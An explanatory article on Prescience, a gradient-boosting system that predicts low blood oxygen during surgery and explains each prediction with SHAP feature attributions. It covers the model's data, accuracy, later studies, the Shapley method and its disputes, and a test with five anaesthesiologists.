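# Prescience: Scott Lundberg's system for predicting and explaining low blood oxygen during surgery

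## Low blood oxygen during surgery and the model that predicts it

Prescience is a machine-learning system that estimates the risk of low blood oxygen in patients under anaesthesia and shows which factors contributed to each estimate. Scott Lundberg, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Washington, developed it with his adviser, Su-In Lee, and a group of anaesthesiologists and anaesthesia researchers in Seattle. Lundberg and Lee devised the algorithms, Bala Nair and Shu-Fang Newman supplied the hospital records, and Jerry Kim recruited the doctors who later tried the system. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* first described Prescience in a preprint of 21 October 2017. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final paper in October 2018.

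Prescience predicts hypoxaemia, a shortage of oxygen in the arterial blood that can harm almost any organ. Lundberg and colleagues associate it with cardiac arrest, disturbed heart rhythm, infection and poor wound healing after the operation, delirium, and too little blood flow to the brain. Hypoxaemia is also common. In *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, Chen, Lundberg and colleagues (2021) counted about 2.3 episodes per operation in their hospital data.

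Anaesthesiologists watch for low blood oxygen with a pulse oximeter, an inexpensive sensor that clips to the finger and continuously estimates SpO2, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. Its reading falls only after the patient's oxygen has fallen, so a doctor who acts on it can shorten an episode but not prevent it. Prevention would require a few minutes' notice, enough to check the breathing tube, raise the oxygen supply or change the ventilator settings. Prescience was an attempt to provide that notice using data the operating room already records.

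### From hospital records to features

The data came from an anaesthesia information management system, which logs readings from the patient monitor and the ventilator every minute. Staff add drugs, procedures and notes by hand. The team used the records of 53,126 procedures at two Seattle hospitals between May 2012 and June 2014, covering about 36,000 patients. They excluded heart and lung transplants, tracheostomies and coronary bypass operations because SpO2 in such cases can reflect machinery, such as a heart-lung machine, more than the patient's condition.

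The data for each procedure included more than 20 fixed items, such as age, weight, diagnosis and type of anaesthesia, and up to 45 streams of data that changed during the operation. The team had to summarise these streams because their type of prediction model needs the same number of inputs, or features, every time, however long the operation has lasted and however irregular the readings are.

For monitor and ventilator readings the team used moving averages in which older readings count for less. A reading taken $t$ minutes ago gets a weight proportional to

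$$2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the half-life. Every stream had three such averages, with half-lives of 6 seconds, 1 minute and 5 minutes, plus a measure of how much the readings had varied lately. Suppose a patient's SpO2 has stood at 98% for a long time and the newest one-minute reading is 94%. The 6-second average drops to 94.0, which is in effect just the latest reading. The 1-minute average is 96.0 and the 5-minute average 97.5. From the gap between the three numbers a model can recover the fact that oxygen is falling, and roughly how fast, without storing the whole history.

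The team treated drugs differently because a dose keeps acting after the injection. They kept running totals of each drug that decayed with half-lives of 5 and 60 minutes, along with the time since the last entry. Words in the diagnosis and procedure notes, such as "eye" or "fracture", also became features. In total, there were 3,905 features for predictions during surgery and 3,797 for predictions before it. The team included whatever the system had recorded rather than choosing features for medical plausibility. They then dropped features with too few recorded values and left the gaps in the rest unfilled.

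### Two predictions and one label

Before the operation, Prescience uses these features to predict the risk of hypoxaemia at any time during surgery. During the operation, it also predicts the risk over the next five minutes in real time, and can update this prediction every minute. Five minutes was a compromise that gives an anaesthesiologist time to act while keeping the danger close enough to deserve immediate attention.

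Hypoxaemia here means an SpO2 of 92% or lower. This threshold falls between the World Health Organization's levels for intervening (below 94%) and for an emergency (below 90%). For the real-time task, the team labelled a minute positive if SpO2 was 92% or lower at any point in the following five minutes, and negative otherwise. They trained only on minutes when the patient's SpO2 was above 92%.

If a patient was heading for hypoxaemia but the anaesthesiologist prevented it by turning up the oxygen, this label counts the case as uneventful. The team could not reliably identify such rescues in the records, so they could not remove them. Prescience therefore estimates the risk of hypoxaemia under usual care, and a low estimate does not mean that the patient would be safe without intervention.

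The team split the data by procedure, so that every minute of an operation fell in the same group. For the initial task, they used 42,420 procedures for training, 5,649 for tuning the settings and 5,057 for the final test. For the real-time task, they used about 8.1 million minutes for training, 1.05 million for tuning and 0.96 million for testing. Splitting the minutes at random would have put near-copies of training minutes in the test data, since a patient at 10:32 looks much like the same patient at 10:31. The team also compressed the test data at the start and did not open the file until they had finished developing the method. A small leak between training and test data may remain, because there were more procedures than patients and someone who had two operations could appear in both.

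### How the model learns

The predictor itself is a gradient boosting machine, which adds up many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions (is the latest tidal volume below some value? is the patient older than some age?) and assigns a number to each group at the end. On its own a small tree predicts poorly. Boosting builds the trees one after another, and fits each new tree to the errors that remain:

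$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\, h_m(x).$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, $F_m$ is the running score after $m$ trees, $h_m$ is the newest tree, and $\eta$ is a small number that limits how much each tree changes the score. The score is in log odds, and the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-F})$ converts it to a probability. The error for each case is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. If the current model predicts a risk of 0.02 for a minute that was followed by hypoxaemia, the error is 0.98, and that case will strongly influence how the next tree scores similar cases. A minute with the same prediction that was not followed by hypoxaemia has an error of only −0.02.

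The real-time model used 1,242 trees, each up to six questions deep, with $\eta$ = 0.2. The team chose 4,000 shallower trees with $\eta$ = 0.1 for the initial model. They trained each tree on a random half of the training data.

### What the accuracy figures mean for alarms

Three measures are common in this field, and the same model can look very different depending on which is used. Two of them are precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of dangerous minutes that the model catches. If 20 out of 1,000 minutes of surgery precede hypoxaemia, and a model raises an alarm in 40 minutes and is correct in 10 of them, its precision is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Its recall is 10 out of 20, or 50%.

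AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on an alarm threshold. If each of the 20 dangerous minutes is paired with each of the 980 quiet ones, the AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the model gave the dangerous minute the higher risk. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The weakness of AUC is that it ignores how rare the event is. In the example, the 30 false alarms make up only 3% of the quiet minutes but three quarters of all alarms.

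Prescience reached an AUC of 0.90 across all the real-time test minutes. Its precision and recall figures are less encouraging, even though they come from a version that the team trained on a larger set of 175,000 procedures and that did notably better than the original. With a strict threshold, this version caught 9% of the minutes with upcoming hypoxaemia, and 70% of its alarms were correct. With a looser threshold, it caught 44%, but only 30% of its alarms were correct.

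For every 1,000 dangerous minutes, the strict setting catches 90 and misses 910, with about 39 false alarms. The loose setting catches 440 but raises more than 1,000 false alarms. These figures count minutes, and one episode can last several minutes, so an alarm that sounded once per episode would sound less often. An anaesthesiologist would still have to choose between missing most of the dangerous minutes and hearing mostly false alarms.

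Predictions with 30% precision can still be useful. Chen and colleagues report that 1.09% of time points in one of their operating-room datasets and 2.19% in the other preceded hypoxaemia. If the rate is about 2%, a random alarm would be right one time in fifty, so 30% precision is about fifteen times better. The model could also mark 60% of all time points as free of hypoxaemia for the next five minutes and be right 99.9% of the time.

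### Simpler models, and the oximeter alone

The team compared boosting, which used 1,242 trees, with a lasso logistic regression, a linear model that gives each feature a fixed weight and sets most of the weights to zero. Boosting's test error was 32% lower in real time but only 6% lower before surgery. The team attributes the larger real-time gain to the amount of data. The real-time model had eight million examples from which to learn how features combine, while the initial model had about 42,000 and no monitor readings. Someone who needed only the preoperative risk could therefore use the linear model and lose little accuracy. Two older methods, a linear model that used only past SpO2 and a detector of unusual readings, also did worse than boosting in real time.

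Recent SpO2 was by far the most important of the model's thousands of features. In *Anesthesiologist-level forecasting of hypoxemia with only SpO2 data using deep learning*, Erion, Chen and colleagues (2017), working in the same laboratory, tested whether the other features were necessary. They did so because a hospital information system for anaesthesia costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while charities distribute oximeters for as little as $250, often to places with few trained anaesthesiologists.

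They gave their models one SpO2 reading for each of the past 60 minutes and kept the same five-minute window and 92% threshold. They discarded any time point at which SpO2 had been below 95% in the previous ten minutes, which removes the easy cases where oxygen is already falling. Hypoxaemia followed 1.7% of the remaining points. The best model, a long short-term memory network (LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step), had an AUC of 0.866, compared with 0.864 for boosted trees and 0.747 for logistic regression.

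Because of the discarded points, 0.866 cannot be fairly compared with Prescience's 0.90. A fairer comparison uses the 523 hard time points that the team had prepared for a test with doctors, since both projects scored their models on them. The full-record model had an AUC of 0.81 on those points and the SpO2-only network had 0.731, so the other features do help when the oximeter has given no warning. The network still did better on those points than anaesthesiologists who had the whole record, though that result depends on the design of the test.

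### Hypoxaemia prediction since 2018

The Seattle group's successor to Prescience kept the boosted trees but replaced the hand-made averages. Chen and colleagues trained a separate LSTM on each monitor signal to predict that signal's next few minutes, then passed the network's internal summary to the trees. By their estimate, the new model predicts about 19% of hypoxaemic events at the same precision at which the Prescience-style model predicts 15%. The summaries were also useful when the networks were transferred between hospitals, so a small hospital could use the networks without seeing another hospital's patient data.

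Several groups in South Korea and China have also worked on the problem, using recordings taken every two seconds. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning-based prediction of intraoperative hypoxemia for pediatric patients*, used 13,130 records from a Seoul children's hospital. Baek, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning*, added a second hospital, in Daejeon, to test whether such models work across hospitals. For adults, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Early Warning of Intraoperative Adverse Events via Transformer-Driven Multi-Label Learning*, trained one network on 873 patients to predict hypoxaemia and five other complications together. The groups' AUCs look similar but aren't directly comparable, because they predicted different things.

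| Model | Patients | Hypoxaemia means | Warning | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescience | Two Seattle hospitals | SpO2 92% or lower | Within 5 minutes | 0.90 |
| Erion and colleagues | Seattle, SpO2 only | 92% or lower, after ten minutes at 95% or above | Within 5 minutes | 0.866 |
| Park and colleagues | Children, Seoul | Below 95%, however briefly | Within 1 minute | 0.904; 0.939 in later patients |
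| Baek and colleagues | Children, Seoul and Daejeon | Below 95% | Within 1 minute | 0.855 in Seoul; 0.850 in Daejeon (a different model) |
| Wang and colleagues | Adults, Seoul | Below 90% for at least a minute | 5, 10 or 15 minutes ahead | 0.883, 0.848, 0.814 |

A shorter window makes the task easier. In a separate check, the Prescience team shortened theirs from five minutes to one, and the AUC rose from 0.922 to 0.941 with no change of method. So the AUC of 0.939 for Korean children doesn't show that the model is better than Prescience, and an AUC of 0.814 at fifteen minutes may well have been harder to achieve.

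The Daejeon test is the most informative of the later results because it shows how a model's performance can change at a new hospital. In Seoul, boosted trees came first of four methods, with an AUC of 0.855. In Daejeon they came last, at 0.786, and a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) led with 0.850. The second hospital contributed only 134 children, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere. But Prescience is also a boosted-tree model, and in *Predicting Hypoxia Using Machine Learning*, a systematic review of 12 studies, Pigat, Geisler and colleagues (2024) found no test of it at an outside hospital. They rated ten of the 12 studies, including Prescience, at high or unclear risk of bias.

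False alarms are still the main obstacle. Baek and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve (roughly the average precision across all thresholds) of 0.04 to 0.06 in Daejeon, where chance would give 0.014. They warn of alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to a device that is so often wrong, and see their model as an aid to awareness but not yet as an alarm. Wang and colleagues did better on their own definition, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 58% at five minutes and 44% at fifteen, but they did not test the network at a second hospital.

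Researchers still disagree about whether SpO2 alone is enough. Pigat and colleagues noticed that models with SpO2 as their only input tended to score higher than models with many inputs. But the studies they compared differed in patients, thresholds and windows, and one of the three SpO2-only studies reported results for just ten patients, at most a minute ahead. Comparisons on the same data favor models with more inputs. In Seoul, Baek and colleagues found that the score of boosted trees fell from 0.855 to 0.766 when they removed every input except SpO2, about the same drop as on the 523 Seattle time points.

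Training on far more data has not easily solved the problem. *A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) describes a large network pretrained on about 2.27 million hours of waveforms, such as heart tracings, blood pressure and airway flow. One of the paper's 19 tests was to detect, but not forecast, an SpO2 below 90% in a 30-second stretch from other waveforms. On this test, pretraining gave no significant advantage over training the same network from scratch.

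In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) reviewed work up to March 2026. They found that machine-learning models consistently predicted the outcomes of surgery and anaesthesia better than conventional clinical scores, but that hospitals have largely not adopted them at the bedside.

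## How the explanations were computed and shown

When Lee and Lundberg asked anaesthesiologists what they needed, the doctors said a prediction alone was not enough. Lee quoted them as saying "We want to know why" in a University of Washington press release of October 2018. Lundberg recalled the same conversations in a 2021 interview on the Python programming podcast Podcast.__init__, where he said that a doctor who gets only a red light has to check everything.

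Lundberg developed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), now a standard tool for explaining machine-learning models. He began with simple linear models and a friend's early work on LIME, a method that fits a linear model around a single prediction. He then connected these to Shapley values, which a few researchers had already applied to explanations. Lundberg and Lee called the result "expectation Shapley values" in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). They renamed it SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and showed that six existing methods were versions of the same additive scheme. Lundberg had written the code for his own use and released it after other graduate students asked for it. In the abstract of his talk *Explainable AI for Science and Medicine*, he says problems in medical machine learning motivated the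 methods.

### Dividing one prediction among many features

A linear model is easy to explain because each feature contributes its weight times its value, but in boosted trees the effect of one feature depends on the others. If the features are revealed one at a time, the change in the prediction credited to each depends on the order. Lundberg demonstrated this in *Explainable Machine Learning with Shapley Values* with a loan model that gave one applicant a 22% risk of repayment problems, compared with an average of 16%. When he revealed the applicant's lack of new accounts first and the 46-year credit history second, the lack of new accounts lowered the risk sharply and the long history raised it. In the opposite order, the long history lowered the risk a little and the lack of new accounts made no difference.

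Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for sharing a payoff among the players of a game solves this by averaging over all possible orders. For Prescience, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(f,x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $M$ features, $S is any group of them without $i$, and $f_x(S)$ is the prediction for patient $x$ from the features in $S$ alone. The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

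An invented example with two features shows the arithmetic. The log odds of hypoxaemia, relative to a typical patient, are 0 when neither feature is known, 0.4 when only a low tidal volume (the volume of gas in each breath) is known, 0.2 when only a high body mass index (BMI) is known, and 1.0 when both are known.

| Order | Low tidal volume adds | High BMI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume first | 0.4 | 0.6 |
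| BMI first | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Together the two features add 0.4 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the average gives half of that surplus to each.

The case for this rule over others is that it alone has certain desirable properties. In the preprint, Lundberg and colleagues list four:

- Efficiency: the shares and a base value $\phi_0$, the average prediction, add up to the patient's prediction, so $f(x)=\sum_{i=0}^{M}\phi_i$.
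- Symmetry: if $f_x(S\cup\{i\})=f_x(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ without $i$ or $j$, then $\phi_i=\phi_j$. Two features with identical effects get equal shares.
- Null effects: if $f_x(S\cup\{i\})=f_x(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i=0$. A feature that never changes the prediction gets nothing.
- Linearity: $\phi_i(f+f',x)=\phi_i(f,x)+\phi_i(f',x)$. The shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each.

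The 2018 paper derives the same formula from two properties, efficiency (which it calls "local accuracy") and consistency. Consistency means that if a feature has a larger effect in one model than in another, no matter which other features are present, its share must not be smaller in the first model. Without consistency, a retrained model could depend more on tidal volume while the display showed a smaller share for tidal volume.

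These proofs concern only how to divide the credit, not how to define $f_x(S)$ when most features are missing. Most later technical criticism of SHAP is about that definition.

### Shortcuts

The team could not compute the exact sum, because Prescience had thousands of features and even sixty features have more than a quintillion subsets. They first grouped features that came from the same source, so that the three SpO2 averages and the measure of recent variation counted as one item. Grouping also kept the doctor from seeing several overlapping entries for the same monitor reading.

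They then evaluated only some of the subsets. The preprint kept the terms with the largest weights, those where a feature joins almost none or almost all of the others. The final version used a sample instead.

Each of these terms needs a prediction with some features missing. Since the team could not retrain the model for every subset, they filled the gaps with values from the training data and averaged the resulting predictions. To save time they condensed the data into 20 typical profiles:

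$$f_x(S) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, f\bigl(x_S,\; z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr),$$

where $x_S$ holds the patient's own values for the features in $S$, $z^{(k)}_{\bar S}$ holds profile $k$'s values for all the others, and $w_k$ is the weight of that profile. To estimate the risk without knowledge of tidal volume, for instance, the program runs the model 20 times with the patient's other readings and a different profile's tidal volume each time.

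The team also expressed the shares in log odds, which have no upper or lower limit. As probabilities, the shares could add up to less than 0 or more than 1.

With these shortcuts, the team's server produced a stable explanation in less than five seconds, fast enough for a risk that Prescience updates every minute. The small number of non-zero inputs, usually fewer than 100 out of thousands, also helped. Lundberg later developed a fast, exact method for explaining tree models. XGBoost, the boosting software behind Prescience, now includes this method, so a similar system built today would not need to sample subsets.

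### The display

Contributions that add in log odds multiply in odds, so the simplest version of the display is a short product. The paper's first example is a 57-year-old patient with liver cancer:

$$0.75 \times 1.4 \times 1.9 \times 1.2 \approx 2.4.$$

The four numbers belong, in order, to a normal pulse, a low tidal volume, a high BMI and all other factors. The patient's odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes are 2.4 times the typical odds, and the normal pulse is the only one of the four that lowers them. "Low" and "high" are relative to the other patients in the team's data and may not match clinical norms.

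An odds ratio can sound more alarming than the actual risk. If the typical risk of low blood oxygen in the next five minutes is 2%, odds 2.4 times as high correspond to a risk of about 4.7%, so the patient's oxygen will probably not drop that low in that time.

A more detailed version shows a horizontal bar made of coloured segments, one for each feature. Purple segments mark features that raise the predicted risk, pushing it to the right, and green segments mark features that lower it, pushing it to the left. The length of each segment shows the size of the feature's contribution. The segments are ordered by size, and the largest are labelled. Lundberg and Lee had used the same design in 2016, in red and blue, for a model of people's incomes. To show an entire operation, the team turned the bar upright and placed the bars for successive minutes side by side, so the doctor can see how the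 total risk and each feature's contribution change over time.

In the paper's example of this chart, the risk jumps because the patient's tidal volume has dropped, and later SpO2 readings confirm that hypoxaemia developed. The team chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the largest segment identifies the real problem.

### Checks on the explanations

The team compared the Shapley shares with a cruder measure of importance. They replaced one group of features with values from other randomly chosen cases, averaged the new predictions, and subtracted that average from the original prediction. The two measures agreed well on the cases from the doctors' test, with an $R^2$ (where 1 is perfect linear agreement) of 0.92 for end-tidal CO2 (the carbon dioxide at the end of each exhaled breath) and 0.81 for inspired oxygen (the percentage of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes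 in).

Some disagreement between the two methods is inevitable. In the invented example, the crude method assigns 0.8 to tidal volume and 0.6 to BMI, which add up to 1.4 instead of 1.0 because it counts their joint effect twice. The high $R^2$ suggests that the sampling worked and that joint effects did not dominate for these two readings. But this evidence is limited because both methods fill in missing features with other patients' values, so an error from that step could affect both without lowering the $R^2$.

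The team also asked four anaesthesiologists, before they had used Prescience, to list the factors that matter most, and merged their answers into one ranking. For the real-time prediction, SpO2 ranked first for both the doctors and the model. For the initial prediction, the doctors ranked BMI first. BMI was also important in Prescience, along with age and the ASA code, a standard grade of how ill a patient is. A feature's importance in the model was its estimated contribution to accuracy over many cases, so the survey tested whether the model as a whole was sensible but provided little evidence about any single explanation.

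The doctors and Prescience differed most clearly over lung disease. For predictions before surgery, the doctors ranked lung disease second and asthma fourth, but neither had much effect on Prescience's predictions. This is probably because the records rarely mentioned them. COPD, a common chronic lung disease, was recorded for only about 1% of procedures, and asthma appeared in 3% of case notes. A patient may well have lung disease even if the display shows nothing about it.

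The databases did not fully capture several direct causes of hypoxaemia, including a breathing tube that had gone too far into one lung, a mucus plug, a leak around the tube, and a blood clot in the lungs. Prescience could detect at most their secondary signs, so the diagnosis was left to the doctor.

In another comparison, the team trained a second boosted model to imitate the doctors' own risk estimates. This model relied much less on SpO2 than Prescience did, and gave about equal importance to end-tidal CO2 and peak airway pressure. The team found the difference striking, but the choice of cases may explain part of it. The doctors' real-time cases all followed a stretch of steady, normal SpO2, so SpO2 was less informative in those cases than it is over whole operations.

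### Reading an explanation as a cause

These explanations describe the model. Lundberg compares SHAP to a controlled experiment on the model's inputs, but warns that applying it to a model of past records does not provide evidence about what would happen to a patient under a different treatment. The 2018 paper includes a similar warning that its feature importances do not imply causation.

One of the labelled features in the hour-long example is succinylcholine, a muscle relaxant that doctors at these hospitals gave to patients whose airway they expected to be difficult. The paper's figure marks it as a "proxy for a difficult airway or full stomach". Withholding the drug would not make the airway any less difficult. The team recommended adding notes like this to non-obvious features before Prescience was used in an operating room.

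Lundberg told the podcast that such patterns were common in hospital data. Doctors give a protective drug to patients they are worried about, and those patients can still have more trouble than others despite the drug. The model then assigns a higher risk to patients who received it. Anyone who took the model's output as advice would conclude that withholding the drug was safer.

Lundberg and colleagues see the explanations as part of the remedy, since a doctor who sees a drug among the main factors can recognise that the risk reflects their own decision. This is an advantage over a score alone, but it depends on the doctor recognising that a factor is a proxy rather than a cause, which is easier for some factors than others. The initial predictions relied on which hospital the patient was in, because one of the two was a major trauma centre. Few doctors would mistake the hospital for a cause,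 but a ventilator setting is much easier to mistake for one.

The team plotted the model's average predicted risk as they varied the inspired oxygen setting and held the other features fixed. Risk rose when inspired oxygen was below 40%, and they suggested that the routine practice of keeping it at 30%, close to room air, might harm patients. Risk also rose at high oxygen levels, which the team attributed to confounding, because sicker patients may get more oxygen. Confounding could also distort the results at low levels. More inspired oxygen may protect patients, but these data cannot establish 40% as a safe minimum, and the team notes that prolonged use of pure oxygen is associated with partial collapse of the lung.

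The same caution applies to the team's estimate that 20% of the risk prediction came from drugs and settings under the anaesthesiologist's control. In the preprint's abstract, many of the extra events that doctors could anticipate with Prescience "may be preventable because they are attributable to modifiable factors". In the more careful published abstract, many of them "may benefit from early intervention because they are associated with modifiable factors". The change was justified because succinylcholine is also under the doctor's control.

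Even within the model, a feature's share can differ from the benefit of correcting that feature. In the invented example, low tidal volume has a share of 0.6, but restoring a typical tidal volume would cut the log odds by 0.8, from 1.0 to 0.2. Lundberg says that SHAP measures how informative a feature was, and that finding which change would help most requires a different method.

The press release shows how easily people can read the explanations as causes. In it, Lundberg says that "Prescience doesn't treat anyone", but Monica Vavilala, an anaesthesiologist and co-author, looks forward to knowing when "there's one aspect that's causing the problem" so that doctors can deal with it first. Doctors can use the display to decide where to look first, but they still have to confirm the cause.

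### The dispute over missing features

The main technical objection to Shapley explanations is about how they fill in missing features. Prescience fills them in with values from typical profiles, ignoring the patient's known values. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with a conditional average, which uses values that are plausible given the known features. They then replaced it with a simpler average that treats features as independent, and stated that assumption.

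The assumption that readings are independent of one another is false in an operating room. Prescience receives a heart rate from the electrocardiogram and a pulse rate from the oximeter, which normally agree. If a patient's heart rate is 130 and the program fills in a pulse of 75, the model has to make a prediction from a combination that was rare or absent in its training data. Grouping the features helps only with the averages of a single reading, which the program replaces together.

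Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They accept that the independent method produces "impossible data points", but point out that the conditional method can give credit to features the model never uses. Suppose a model's output is just the heart rate, measured on a standard scale where this patient scores 1. The patient's pulse also scores 1 and has a correlation of 0.9 with the heart rate. The independent method gives the heart rate the full 1 and the pulse 0. The conditional method gives them 0.55 and 0.45, because most of the heart rate can be predicted from the pulse alone.

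Chen and colleagues say the right choice depends on the purpose. They recommend the independent method, which is "true to the model", for finding out why a particular model gave its answer, and the conditional method, which is "true to the data", for learning about the world through the model.

They supported this with two experiments. In the first, they set loan applicants' features to average values one at a time, in the order each method ranked them, and the independent method's order lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional method recovered more of the 40. The loan result was close to guaranteed, since in a linear model the independent method ranks features by exactly how much this change would move the prediction. Both experiments also used linear models, which apply the same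 formula to impossible inputs as to realistic ones. Prescience's boosted trees can behave arbitrarily on impossible inputs, so the objection is stronger against Prescience, and these experiments can't fully answer it.

Doctors could also use Prescience for both purposes, to learn about the model and about the world. They might want to know why the predicted risk has jumped, or what is wrong with the patient. The independent method suits the first question. Neither method answers the second, because even a perfect conditional average would attribute risk from the difficult airway to succinylcholine.

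Researchers have still not settled which method to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the choice between the two is often the most consequential one in a Shapley explanation, and notes that they agree only when features are independent. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls the impossible inputs "a genuine cost" when the aim is to find which features carry information. The most common open-source packages still use the independent method, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). Its explanations may also be easier to read. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts who were shown several variants gave the highest clarity ratings to the one that treats every missing feature as independent of all the others, although it produces the most unrealistic inputs.

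Sampling also makes the explanations uncertain. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) kept models for a diabetes dataset fixed and changed only the random seed of the explanation. Two runs for the same person had the same three leading features 77.0% of the time with the independent method and 83.9% with the conditional one. If a display labels only the largest factors, this variation could change which ones it labels. Prescience avoided one source of the variation by using the same 20 profiles each time, but the Prescience paper gives no figure for how stable the leading factors were.

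Researchers have recently tried to build causal knowledge into the shares themselves. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts diabetes from blood sugar and carbohydrate intake. A carbohydrate-rich breakfast gets a negative share, as if it protected against diabetes, when it only offers a harmless explanation for high blood sugar. A green segment in the Prescience display could arise in the same way. Most methods that correct for this need a diagram of what causes what, usually drawn by experts. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the diagram from data instead. The Prescience team had no such diagram and relied on the anaesthesiologist to supply the causal knowledge.

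## The test with five anaesthesiologists

To find out whether Prescience could help doctors predict hypoxaemia, the team replayed recorded operations to five practising anaesthesiologists on a web page. The operations came from the test data, which the team had not used to train the model. Each doctor made 198 initial predictions before surgery and 523 real-time predictions during it.

For each case, the doctor saw the electronic record up to that moment and used a slider to estimate the patient's risk relative to a normal, acceptable risk. A setting of 3.4 meant 3.4 times the normal risk, and 0.01 meant a hundredth of it. The team scored the estimates by AUC, the chance that a case with hypoxaemia is rated riskier than one without. Only the order of a doctor's estimates affects AUC, so a doctor who set every slider twice as high as a colleague did would get the same score.

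In about half the cases, the doctor also saw Prescience's predicted risk and the coloured bar that explained it. The team split the cases into two sets so that no doctor would judge the same case both with and without this help. The first set had 100 initial tasks and 260 real-time tasks, and the second had 98 and 263. The team randomly assigned each doctor to receive help on one set, with three doctors helped on the first and two on the second. The cases from both sets came in random order.

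Every doctor worked both with and without Prescience, so one unusually good or bad doctor could not create the difference alone. But because the assisted and unassisted cases were mixed, a doctor could learn from the assisted ones what Prescience relied on and apply it to the others. That would make the measured benefit too small.

### How the team chose the cases

About half the operations in the initial task included hypoxaemia, and in the real-time task it followed about a third of the time points. Hypoxaemia is much rarer in practice. Erion and colleagues found that it followed only 1.7% of the time points at which SpO2 had been steady for ten minutes.

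Oversampling the rare hypoxaemia events saves the doctors' time and does not in itself change the AUC, but it makes alarms look much more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose a doctor raises an alarm at half of the time points that precede hypoxaemia and at a tenth of the others. If a third of all time points precede hypoxaemia, 71% of the alarms are correct, but if 1.7% do, only 8% are correct.

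The team also restricted the real-time cases to clear ones. A time point counted as positive only if SpO2 had been at least 95% for the previous ten minutes and then fell to the hypoxaemic range within the next five minutes. It counted as negative only if SpO2 stayed at 95% or above for ten minutes before and ten minutes after. The team left out everything in between, such as a dip to 93% or a fall that came seven minutes later.

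They did this to make the differences between the doctors and the model as large as possible, so that the doctors would have to judge fewer cases. This is a reasonable way to detect a difference, but the size of that difference applies only to sudden falls from stable readings. Over a whole operation, many episodes follow an earlier dip that the doctor can see on the oximeter, and Prescience probably adds less in those cases.

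The team estimated how the doctors would have done on the full set of nearly one million test minutes, which no doctor had judged. They used the likelihood ratio, which is the share of events that trigger an alarm divided by the share of event-free minutes that do. They assumed the doctors' ratio would stay in the same proportion to Prescience's as on the 523 selected points. On this assumption, Prescience's alarms were far more precise than the doctors' would have been. The assumption probably favours Prescience, because the selected points exclude cases where doctors have an obvious warning.

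### Results

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| In real time | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Without help, the doctors did only somewhat better than guessing (0.5). With Prescience they did much better on both tasks.

The team used bootstrap resampling to check whether chance could explain the gains. They repeatedly drew a new set of cases from the tested ones, with some cases repeated and others left out, and measured how often the advantage disappeared. The doctors' improvement with Prescience had a P-value below 0.0001 on both tasks. The final paper gives the same value for Prescience's lead over the unassisted doctors, but the preprint reported higher P-values for that lead, 0.0003 before surgery and 0.0068 in real time, with the same AUCs. The final paper specifies that the test measured the area between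 the curves, which may explain the change.

Resampling the cases shows whether the same five doctors would probably have improved on other cases of the same kind. To test whether other doctors would improve too, the team also resampled the doctors, which gave a P-value of zero, and ran a t-test, which gave a value below 0.001. The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because if all five doctors improved, every resample of them will also show an improvement, regardless of how other doctors would have done.

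On both tasks, the assisted doctors scored lower than Prescience did alone, though they could have matched it by copying its number onto the slider. Assistance closed about 70% of the gap between their unassisted scores and Prescience's for predictions made before surgery, and about 80% for those made in real time. The team concluded that when doctors moved their estimates away from Prescience's, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

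One purpose of an explanation is to help a doctor notice when the model is wrong. If the explanations had helped the doctors do this, their corrections should have raised their score above the model's, but the test showed no sign of that.

The shortfall could have less damaging explanations. A doctor who agreed with Prescience but set the slider imprecisely would also lose some accuracy. The real-time gap is only 0.03, and the team reported no significance test for it. The doctors also had little information that the model lacked, since both worked from the same records. In an operating room, a doctor might know that the surgeon is about to inflate the abdomen with gas, which one anaesthesiologist in the team's earlier survey listed as a risk for hypoxaemia.

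### Prediction and explanation together

The published abstract attributes the doctors' improvement to interpretable risks and their contributing factors. But the assisted doctors always saw the risk and its explanation together. The test therefore shows that the combination helped, but not how much of the gain, if any, came from the explanation.

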